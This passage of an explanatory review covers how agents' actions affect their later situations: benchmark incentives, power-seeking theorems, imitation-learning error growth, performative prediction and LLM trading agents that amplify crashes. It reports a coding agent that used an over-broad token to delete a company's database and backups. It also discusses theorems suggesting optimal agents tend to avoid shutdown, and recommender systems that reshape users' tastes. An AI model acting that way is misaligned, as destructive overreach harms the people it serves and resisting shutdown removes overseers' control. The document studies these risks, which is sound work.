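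In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that common benchmarks reward agents for proceeding when they should pause. They cite earlier work on web agents that gave a score of zero both to an agent that declined to act and to one that leaked a credit card number. In their alternative, an agent pauses when it lacks a required input, cannot verify the current situation or is not authorised to take the next step. It then asks a question, runs one limited check or hands over to a person. In a preliminary test of 144 scenarios, their system blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and scored 75% to 92% for usability on authorised tasks. Grigorev's agent would have needed to verify the current situation by comparing the state file with the list of duplicates.

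Engineers can also change the tool itself. In April 2026, a coding agent sent a single request to the cloud provider Railway that deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but requests from other programs took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to those requests.

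The tool enforces the delay, so waiting does not depend on the agent's judgement. The delay works well for a live database, whose absence people notice within minutes, but offers less protection for a file that a program reads once a month. Grigorev also added backups outside Terraform's control and a nightly test that restores one and checks that it works. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

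### Agents that keep their own options open

An agent may also preserve options because they are useful for its own goal. Suppose one branch leads to outcome A, while another lets the agent choose among B, C and D. If the four rewards are random and independent, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. An agent that wants the highest reward will therefore take the second branch three times out of four.

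Turner and colleagues generalised this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define an agent's power in a state as the highest value it could obtain from there, averaged across many possible reward functions, after adjusting for discounting and excluding the state's own reward. If the rewards in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent stays at the outcome it chooses, the first branch has a power of 0.5 and the second 0.75.

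Their theorem applies to a finite Markov decision process in which rewards depend only on the state. Suppose the states can be relabelled so that everything the agent could do after one action matches something it could do after a second action, which may also offer further possibilities. Then for most reward functions, the second action is at least as good as the first for an optimal agent.

"Most" here means that if any reward function's rewards are assigned to the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting versions favour the second action as favour the first. For example, four different rewards can be assigned to A, B, C and D in 24 ways, and the best reward falls on B, C or D in 18 of them. The theorem matters for AI safety because shutting an agent down may lead to one final state, while leaving it on leads to many. If the agent maximises its average reward over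 the long run, most reward functions then favour staying on.

This result applies to optimal policies, which training does not generally produce. The result also relies on counting reward functions, regardless of which ones developers are likely to create. A developer who rewards an agent for shutting down on request has not picked a reward at random. The count can also depend on how the model divides up the world. If A were split into five separate outcomes that the agent could choose between, the first branch would contain the best outcome five times in eight.

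The result weakens if the extra options are slow to reach. If the delay reduces the value of B, C and D by a third, and rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, each branch is best half the time. The result also depends on the agent making the later choice. If chance picks between B, C and D, the second branch is worth only their average, which beats A half the time.

### Gallow, Tarsney and the replies

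Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, including self-preservation and resources. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined this wider claim by asking what rational agents would choose if their desires were random. He found a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later, which agrees with the simple example. He also found biases towards keeping one's present desires and leaving less to chance.

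The last of these can be small. Suppose an agent can choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others, and the values of all four follow the same normal distribution. The coin toss is best about 30% of the time, and each certain outcome about 35%, because averaging two values makes an extreme result less likely.

Gallow found no general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe. A bias towards more choices does not by itself mean that an agent would harm people to get them.

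Christian Tarsney partially defends the claim in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He concludes that it contains some truth but may be of little use for prediction, because it's often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, an agent might have to choose between more computing time and access to a laboratory, each of which would let it do things the other would not. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal and is therefore easier to compare with other options.

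Other work addresses the gap between optimal and trained agents. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the theorem to many non-optimal decision-makers, provided that changing their goals can redirect them towards different outcomes. Turner has since distanced himself from the 2021 paper but still defends this later one. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) considered an agent that learns one of the goals consistent with its training rewards and then meets a new situation. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent would probably avoid shutdown. Their result is closer to real training, but it still assumes that the agent learns a goal at random from that set and pursues it well. Experiments are needed to show whether a particular model does so.

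### Whose options count

An agent can preserve other people's options without gaining more of its own, and these two goals can conflict. Suppose an agent copies a company's database to a private server, keeps the only password and deletes the original. The agent can still restore everything, so relative reachability barely penalizes it, even though the company has lost access to its data.

The formula measures what the agent can reach rather than what the company can reach. It also penalises only losses, so an agent can acquire more access than it needs without penalty. Attainable utility penalises gains as well as losses, which gives the agent a reason not to accumulate power. But it still measures the agent's abilities, and people's options can shrink while those abilities stay the same.

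Sometimes people want an option removed. A user who asks a company to erase personal data wants the deletion to be permanent, so an agent that keeps a copy to be safe fails at the task. A short delay can still guard against a mistaken request, as long as the deletion then goes ahead.

Railway's 48-hour delay preserves customers' ability to recover data, and narrower access tokens separately limit what an agent can do. The agent in the PocketOS case had found a token on the user's computer that gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project.

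## Models that act on data their own earlier actions produced

An action can also change the data an agent uses for its next decision. Suppose engineers record a careful human driver and train a program to predict the driver's steering from each view of the road. The program then drives the car itself. This method, called behaviour cloning, is the simplest kind of imitation learning, in which a program learns from an expert's example instead of from rewards.

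The human nearly always kept to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge. If the program makes a small mistake and the car drifts towards the edge, the program's next input is unlike most of its training data. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car even further from where the human drove. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) credits Pomerleau with first observing this loop in imitation learning, in 1989.

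Testing the program on more recordings of the same driver would not reveal the problem, because the human's steering determined every view in them. Testing a trading program on recorded share prices has a similar weakness, because those prices do not react to the program's trades.

### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how costly this can be. Let ε be the probability that the program's action differs from the expert's, measured in the situations the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps

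program's average cost ≤ expert's average cost + T²ε

The extra error can therefore grow with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a drive can quadruple it.

Suppose ε is 1% and the drive has 100 steps. If the program recovered from each error immediately, it would make one error on average. If the first error instead left the car lost for the rest of the drive, the probability of being lost by step t would be 1 − 0.99^t. Summed over 100 steps, that is about 37 bad steps on average.

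| Steps | Bad steps if errors stay separate | Bad steps if the first error spoils the rest | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

Between 10 and 20 steps, the figure in the third column almost quadruples. It grows more slowly on longer drives because the number of bad steps cannot exceed the total number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the extra cost does grow with T² in some problems, so a better guarantee needs either further assumptions or a different way of training.

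### Letting the program make its own mistakes

Their paper introduced a different way of training, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation):

1. Train a program on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the program drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new program and go back to step 2.

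The data soon include views from the edge of the lane, along with the steering that would bring the car back. After enough rounds, the best program's extra cost is at most about uTε. Here ε is the error rate in situations the programs themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it.

If the expert needs about three steps to recover, u is 3, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds a cost of about 3. If one error can ruin the whole drive, u can be as high as 100, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the original one. This happens when the car leaves the safe set, because even the expert could not save it then. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, asking an expert for corrections gives no advantage over behaviour cloning.

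The early programs make many mistakes, which would be dangerous in a real car, so DAgger can let the expert drive some of the time in the first rounds. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

### When the growth is milder, and when it is much worse

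The T² bound takes the error rate per step as given. But a long demonstration also contains more examples than a short one, which can lower that rate. In 2024, Dylan Foster and others proved a bound that depends on the number of demonstrations and not on their length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate it as

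D² ≤ 2 · ln(N/δ) / n

D measures how much the program's drives differ from the expert's, N is the number of policies the program could have learned, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and a δ of 5%, D is at most 0.06. If each drive's total score is between 0 and 1, the program's average score is at most 0.06 below the expert's, whether a drive has 100 steps or 10,000.

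This result has two conditions. Training must penalise the program by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, as language-model training normally does, and one of the N policies must match the expert exactly. Language models are unlikely to meet the second condition. Predicting the next token is behaviour cloning with human writers as the experts, and a model of limited size cannot represent all human writing perfectly.

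Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if no available policy exactly matches the one that produced the training data, a model's errors can grow with the length of the text, even when one of the available policies is good. The data contain enough information to avoid this, but the only known general method needs an impractical amount of computation. For any method that adds up a separate penalty for each token, the error grows in proportion to length in the worst case.

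The expert may also make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who acts at random on a small share of steps, and a program that has to match what the expert would achieve without these random actions. If the share is 1%, a 100-step recording has a 37% chance of containing no random actions, but a 1,000-step recording has a 0.004% chance. They prove that the number of recordings the program needs grows exponentially with the length of the recordings.

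The number grows much more slowly, as a power of the length, if the program acts and the same imperfect expert gives the action it would choose at every step. Developers of language models use a similar method, on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model evaluates each token. On arithmetic and school mathematics problems, Sriraman and colleagues' version did far better than copying the teacher's answers when the teacher was noisy, and about as well when it was not.

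Errors can grow fastest when actions are continuous. A program can choose exactly the same word or chess move as an expert, but its steering angle will almost always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic program can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a stable system, where a small disturbance would die out if the program did nothing.

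Recordings of an expert who stays on course show little about how the system behaves off course, so two different systems can fit the same recordings, and a correction that steadies one can destabilise the other. If a program trained on the recordings makes corrections that enlarge each deviation by 10% a step, an error of one millimetre grows to almost 14 metres after 100 steps. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, a controller that did nothing ended up with smaller errors than any of the trained ones.

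They also prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations limit the problem. Another remedy is action chunking, in which a robot chooses several actions at once and carries them out before it observes again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) casts doubt on the common explanation that chunking works because fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to build up. In its model, the error of an ordinary policy can grow as 2^H over H steps, while chunks of k actions limit the growth to roughly (k + 1)^(H/k). Over 20 steps, that is about a million for the ordinary policy and about 3,000 for chunks of four. But a policy that chose one action at a time, using an older observation, got the same reduction. The benefit therefore seems to come from predicting the expert's actions from earlier states, so a robot may not have to give up its ability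 to react in the middle of a chunk.

### Language models that read their own answers

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that language models make more errors when their input contains their own earlier errors, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning.

The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

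If the chance of an error were the same on every turn, a model that failed on 1% of turns would take 69 turns to fall to a 50% success rate. Falling to 50% within 15 turns requires an average failure rate of at least 4.5% per turn, so the rate must have risen well above its starting level.

The rise could come from the growing length of the input or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones in the same format and chose the share that was wrong. They then measured accuracy on turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error did not automatically lower the score.

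Both causes lowered accuracy. With an error-free history, accuracy on turn 100 was lower than on turn 1, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models lost less accuracy over long histories, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history was error-free. But greater size did not remove the effect of planted errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because training teaches models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after many mistakes is another mistake.

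The effect can matter even when it is less severe than in the lost car case. If a model fails on 1% of turns until its first error and on 5% afterwards, it makes about 2.5 errors in 100 turns on average, compared with one if the rate stayed at 1%.

Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct results more than likely continuations. Another is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history, and their new reasoning did not refer back to old answers. The experiment does not show which reason matters more.

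Models without reasoning also lasted for more turns when they saw only the most recent ones. This works because the task requires only the last total and the new word. An agent that needs to remember an instruction from its first hour could not safely drop everything older than a few turns. Asking models to check their earlier work was less successful. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the longer answers soon filled the context window, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes while checking.

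Sinha and colleagues also reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs in three agent benchmarks, and judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. This is weaker evidence, since an agent may repeat a mistake because it never knew the right approach, and nobody changed the history to test for that. The main experiments used models from 2025, so they provide little evidence about how often the leading models of late 2026 fail in this way.

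### A wrong number that stays wrong

An old error can also persist without making new ones more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) turned off reasoning in the small model Qwen3-8B and gave it a ledger of 400 records, one at a time. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed, add two numbers and flag any code it had seen before. Its answers stayed in its input.

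The count was correct in all 8,000 steps on each of two computers. Serval then altered one answer in the history so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. Because it kept adding one, each later line would pass Sinha and colleagues' test even though the count was wrong. When a reminder of the correct count came before each new record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

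Extra text in the input could also cause counting errors. When a block of irrelevant text came before each record, the count went wrong at some point in all 20 runs, but there was no clear effect on the additions. A list of the codes seen so far helped the model spot duplicates but also led to counting errors in every run. Adding reminders or search results to an agent's input may therefore improve one part of its work and damage another.

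Serval next tested whether a reminder could protect the count from the irrelevant text, in 20 runs of 200 steps for each condition.

| Text before each record | Runs with a wrong count |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 |
| Irrelevant text and the correct count | 0 |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral sentence as long as the reminder | 19 |

A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, only four recovered and then stayed correct to the end.

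The results suggest that software should store important parts of the state outside the model and repeat them to the model often. Ordinary code can keep a count, as Knight's router could have done with its own trades. Tracking a fact such as what a customer has agreed to would be much harder, because the software might record it incorrectly. The experiment tested only one small model on an artificial task, and a model that reasons first might behave differently.

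### Actions mistaken for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate fault that can occur even if a model has learned its training data perfectly and has made no mistakes so far.

In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of what the expert opened and found, but the records leave out what the expert knew. Every opened box in these records contains the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%.

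The same fault could affect a model trained on medical records. Suppose half of all patients with a certain cough have a bacterial infection and the rest have a virus. Based on a test result that is missing from the records, doctors prescribe antibiotics to 90% of the patients with a bacterial infection and 10% of the others. A patient with a recorded prescription therefore has a 90% chance of having a bacterial infection. If the model prescribes antibiotics without seeing the test result, the chance of a bacterial infection is still 50%, but a model that treats its own prescription as evidence will estimate it at 90%.

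The error can persist despite evidence against it. Suppose 80% of patients with bacterial infections improve on antibiotics, compared with 40% of other patients, and this patient does not improve. The estimated chance of a bacterial infection should fall from 50% to 25%. The mistaken model's estimate falls only from 90% to 75%, so it may well prescribe more antibiotics.

Ortega and colleagues' solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which causal theory writes as do(a). If θ is the hidden fact and a is the action, then

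P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The model's choice alone does not change its belief about θ, but the model can still learn from what happens next. The problem also disappears if the model has all the information the expert had, because the expert's action then reveals nothing more. The problem does not arise in standard reinforcement learning, because the model of the world takes the agent's actions as inputs and does not predict them.

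Training can also teach a model to make the distinction. In DAgger, for example, the model acts and an expert shows what they would have done at that point, so the model learns from the expert's choices and not from its own.

### Retraining on results that the model influenced

Developers often retrain a model on recent data, which an earlier version may have affected. Since 2020, researchers have studied this problem under the name performative prediction. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives the example of a student who hears that they will probably do badly in an exam, so they study less and get a lower grade. The prediction then looks accurate, and a model retrained on the result will make the same prediction again.

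Suppose a shop stocks q units of a product, and customers want the product more when they see more of it on the shelf. Demand, measured by the price they will pay for each unit, is 1 + 0.25q. The shop's costs are q²/2, so its payoff is

demand × q − q²/2

If the shop treats the last demand it observed as fixed, the best amount to stock equals that demand. Starting with an empty shelf, it observes a demand of 1 and stocks 1 unit. Demand rises to 1.25, so it stocks 1.25, then 1.31, and settles at 1.33 with a payoff of 0.89. If the shop instead accounts for its own effect on demand, it chooses the stock q that maximizes its payoff, q − 0.25q². The maximum payoff is 1, at 2 units.

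The shop's forecast is exactly right at 1.33 units, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the lost income. Researchers call 1.33 units performatively stable and 2 units performatively optimal. To find the better amount, the shop has to learn how demand responds to stock, for instance by stocking 1 unit one week and 2 the next.

Repeated retraining is certain to settle down if

ε < γ/β

ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's decision changes by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the decision changes, and β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data shift by one unit. In this example, the loss is the negative of the payoff. For the shop, ε is 0.25 and both γ and β are 1, so each round cuts the distance to the stable point to a quarter of what it was. If each extra unit raised demand by 1.25, the condition would fail and the shop would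 order more every time until its shelf was full.

Retraining can settle on a bad result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* discusses a case where ε lies between half of γ/β and γ/β, and retraining leads to the worst possible point. In the shop example, suppose nobody wants the product unless they see it, so a stock of q units produces a demand of 0.75q, and the shelf holds 10 units. A shop that starts with 8 units has a payoff of 16. It observes a demand of 6 and cuts its stock to 6 units, which lowers the payoff to 9. Further retraining moves both stock and payoff towards zero, although a full shelf would have given a payoff of 25.

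Recent work on performative reinforcement learning extends these ideas to settings where what happens next can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on the state and the action. For example, if people learn that a self-driving car always gives way, they may start to cut in front of it. Adding other drivers' expectations to the state could turn this back into an ordinary Markov decision process, but the car cannot observe those expectations directly, and they may change over months.

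According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods retrain repeatedly until they reach a stable policy, even though a better one may exist. One of these methods lets the environment adjust gradually to each new policy. The 2025 paper aims for the optimal policy instead. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also covers cases with several models, such as competing mortgage lenders, where each model's predictions can affect the data the others receive.

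### Systems that change people's preferences

The environment that responds to a system may be a person. *Position* (2026) gives the example of a recommendation system that changes a user's preferences by repeatedly suggesting the same kind of content.

Suppose a user watches documentaries for 50 minutes a day if a system recommends them. If it recommends celebrity gossip instead, the user watches for only 40 minutes on the first day, but each day of gossip raises the daily viewing time by 4 minutes. A system that maximises today's viewing time recommends documentaries. Over ten days, documentaries bring 500 minutes and gossip brings 580, so a system that maximises the ten-day total recommends gossip from the start. In this example, a system that plans for more than six days can increase total viewing time by changing what the user likes.

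A system with a short horizon lacks that reason, but the risk remains. If the system happens to recommend gossip for the first three days, perhaps as an experiment, the user will watch it for 52 minutes on the fourth day. From then on, even a system that looks only one day ahead will choose gossip. *Position* argues that many deployed systems need to keep learning because their environments change. In this example, however, retraining on the new viewing data would only confirm the choice of gossip.

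In this example, it is also unclear what the system should maximise. Ten days of gossip was the worse choice by the user's tastes on the first day, but the better one by their tastes on the tenth. A system that relies on the user's latest ratings can therefore improve its score by changing the user's tastes.

A designer could penalise a system for changing users' preferences, but as with other side effects, the penalty needs a baseline. One option is how the user's tastes would have changed without the system's influence. Nobody can observe this for a single person, but a company could estimate it by giving a randomly chosen group of users a different kind of recommendation and comparing how their tastes develop with how other users' tastes do.

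## Language-model agents that trade and run shops

A language-model agent that manages money can face several of these problems at once. Each loss shrinks its account, its orders may move prices, and its notes become part of its later input. Researchers have studied such agents in live markets, on recorded prices and in simulated shops.

### Two fleets of trading agents

T. J. Barton and colleagues at DX Research Group describe two fleets of agents in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. The group built both platforms, so it is reporting on its own products, but the account is not flattering.

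The first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, traded with real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users funded 3,505 accounts, each run by a copy of the same Qwen3 model. About every five minutes, each agent could buy or sell one of 12 memecoins (highly speculative crypto tokens) or do nothing. The median account ended with 49% of its starting value, and only 16% of accounts made a profit.

Each trade cost 2.3% in fees. An agent that moved its whole account into a token and back out 15 times would have lost half its money even if prices had never changed. The agents also tended to trade together. On March 1, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 waves of selling, each with at least ten accounts selling within ten minutes. These were real trades, so one agent's sale could lower the value of what the others still held.

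The second fleet, DXAP, started in June 2026. Users designed their own agents, and about 100 were active at a time. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and allow leverage. Most accounts held $10,000 of pretend money and traded at live prices, while a few used small amounts of real money.

By late July, the second fleet's closed trades had lost $217,000. Without fees, the loss would still have been $148,000. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for a sample of small traders on the same exchange.

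### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

In the second fleet, each position had its own margin, so an agent kept the rest of its account after a liquidation. At 5x leverage, a price move of about 20% against the position would use up its margin.

Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how volatile the market had been over the previous day. The fourth column of the table divides the 20% by a typical day's price move, assuming price moves in different hours are independent.

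| Market | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Typical daily moves to lose the margin | Positions liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5 | 13.3 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5 | 8.3 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5 | 5.8 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5 | 4.3 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5 | 3.4 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5 | 2.3 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

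Median leverage was 5 in every group, although volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest. An agent in the most volatile markets would have needed leverage of about 0.9, which means not borrowing, to stay as far from liquidation as in the calmest markets.

Only 205 of the 6,400 positions (3.2%) ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of gross losses (the sum of all losing trades), so the median return does not reflect most of the losses.

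Users' settings seem to have mattered more than volatility, which does not fully explain the liquidations because the rate stopped rising after the third group. Agents that followed recent price trends and used the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations. About 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% of all other positions. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings held 411 positions and had no liquidations.

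The platform's developers also tried to make agents calculate how far the price could move before liquidation and state the result before opening a position. The agents did so 45% of the time. They chose the same position sizes either way, and 5.8% of the positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of those without one. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade, so the calculation probably did not cause the extra liquidations. But the result shows that calculating the correct distance was not enough to make the agents more careful.

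### What pretend money leaves out

The simulated accounts bought and sold at the current market price, however large the order, so their trades had no price impact. They also paid none of the regular funding charges on perpetual futures. The platform liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have, so liquidations would probably have been more frequent with real money.

These simplifications remove part of each agent's effect on its own future, including how one forced sale can help trigger another. The effect is tiny for one $5,000 position in a busy market, but it could matter if many agents held the same position, as the first fleet's agents often did.

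The most promising remedy in the study was an automatic order to close each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. Barton and colleagues recalculated the results as if every position had such an order, again assuming that the sales would not have moved the price. The average result improved by 0.39% of the position, and about 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. None of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the fleet profitable.

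### Agents against simple rules

Judging whether a losing agent traded badly requires knowing what a simpler method would have earned. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) compared six models with five textbook trading rules. Each model started with $100,000, could hold up to ten of 56 large US stocks, and made a decision every fifth trading day. The test covered a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The table shows total returns, with each model's runs averaged.

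| Strategy | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models | −0.6% to 8.1% | −8.4% to 1.4% | 0.9% to 25.4% |
| Trend following | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| Four other rules | −6.5% to 4.9% | −16.3% to −4.2% | 2.2% to 27.6% |
| Holding an S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |

Trend following beat all six models in 2020 and 2026. But it was the best of five rules in those years, which nobody could have been sure of in advance. Four of the models beat the other four rules in 2026, and five beat trend following in 2022.

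The models did well in 2022 mainly because they held less than half of their money in stocks. In 2020, they cut their stock holdings too late. On average, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February and 14% at its low in March. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they had raised that share only to 42%. Each sale near the low reduced what the agent could gain from the recovery.

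Wang separated stock-picking skill from the market's overall return by calculating each run's alpha, the part of the return that exposure to the market and to common investment styles does not explain. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. Replacing each stock an agent traded with a random one from the same industry gave about equally good results.

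A single run is weak evidence about which model is better. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. This is a reason for caution about earlier, more favourable results, such as the promising returns from two months of live testing reported in *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025). One of its agents, running on GPT-4.1, made 41% on Tesla shares with smaller swings than the shares had. But holding the shares would have made 47%, and live markets cannot be replayed to find out how much of the agent's result was luck.

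Wang also gave three models an account that let them hold positions worth up to twice their own money. None chose to borrow. Their positions reached at most 125% of their own money, and only because prices moved between decisions. The DXAP agents' median leverage of 5 therefore does not generalize to all language models. In that fleet, leverage rose with a risk setting users chose and closely followed any figure users wrote in their instructions.

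The models in Wang's test were small or mid-sized, so the results are weaker evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The test charged each order for its estimated price impact but, like other backtests, left later prices unchanged. This simplification matters little for one $100,000 account trading the largest US stocks, but much more for hundreds of agents reacting to the same news.

### When hundreds of agents sell together

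Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a market in which agents' sales affect the price. They first asked each of three models what it would do with 300 shares in a range of situations. After an alarming headline, all three usually sold the whole position. When only the price fell, GPT-5.6 Luna did nothing, DeepSeek V4 Flash usually sold if the fall was large and the position was already losing money, and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes bought and sometimes sold.

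Wang and Saxena then placed up to 800 agents that followed these answers in a market for a share worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, though not all at the same moment. Other traders bought 80 shares a second for each dollar the price was below $100.

The price should stop falling once these traders buy as fast as others sell. If a large investor sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, that should happen after a fall of about $2.50 from $100. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%. A group of 400 agents also holds 120,000 shares, but after a headline most of those shares reach the market within four minutes. At that rate, the price should fall by about $6 from $100. In the simulation it fell by 9.6%, partly because the market became thinner as prices grew more volatile.

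Wang and Saxena count a price fall of at least 5% as a crash. After the headline, DeepSeek agents caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. The headline did not change what the share was worth, and without agents the price barely moved.

Agents can also worsen a price fall that someone else starts. Wang and Saxena modelled a fall on the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. Without agents, heavy selling by an outside investor lowered the price by 9.2%. With 400 DeepSeek agents the price fell 17.3%, and with 800 it fell 23.7%. As the price fell, more agents had losses on their positions. Those losses led them to sell, which pushed the price down further. This resembles forced selling by a fund that has borrowed money, but nobody here had borrowed any. Luna agents made no difference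 because they ignored price changes.

Spreading the sales out helped somewhat. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of headline runs instead of all of them, but 600 agents still caused one in 97%. The 2010-style fall was 13.3% with 400 agents on varied cycles, compared with 17.3% when all agents decided every four minutes and 35.9% when they decided every minute.

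Larger markets take more agents to crash. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every headline run. That number is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, though the comparison assumes that all 1,500 agents trade the same share and follow the same model.

### Why the exchange pause did not start

Wang and Saxena added the US trading pause for single stocks, which starts only if the price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds. In their version, the range extended 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes.

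After the headline, the rule did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price could drop 8.2% in total without staying at the limit long enough to trigger a pause. In the 2010-style fall, which began more sharply, trading paused about twice per run. The pauses reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%, still deeper than the fall without agents.

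Limits on the agents themselves worked better. Wang and Saxena tested two that operate outside the language model. A freeze blocks all the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. A loss limit, combined with a cap of 300 shares per agent, stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of its position's value. The table shows the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

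| Limits | After the headline | Investor sells 120,000 shares | 2010-style fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without limits | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit and cap | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| All three | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The loss limit was less effective after the headline because many agents sold before they had lost anything. The freeze caught those sales, but it also caused false alarms. In an hour without a shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

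A rule that protects one account can be dangerous when hundreds of accounts use it. Under Wang and Saxena's loss limit, an agent that reaches the 3% threshold keeps its shares. They also tried a stop-loss, which sells the shares at the same threshold. In 400 of 450 runs, the price then fell by more than half, because each wave of sales pushed other agents past their own thresholds. Barton and colleagues' exit rule also sells after a small loss, but it improved results in a market where sales had no effect on the price.

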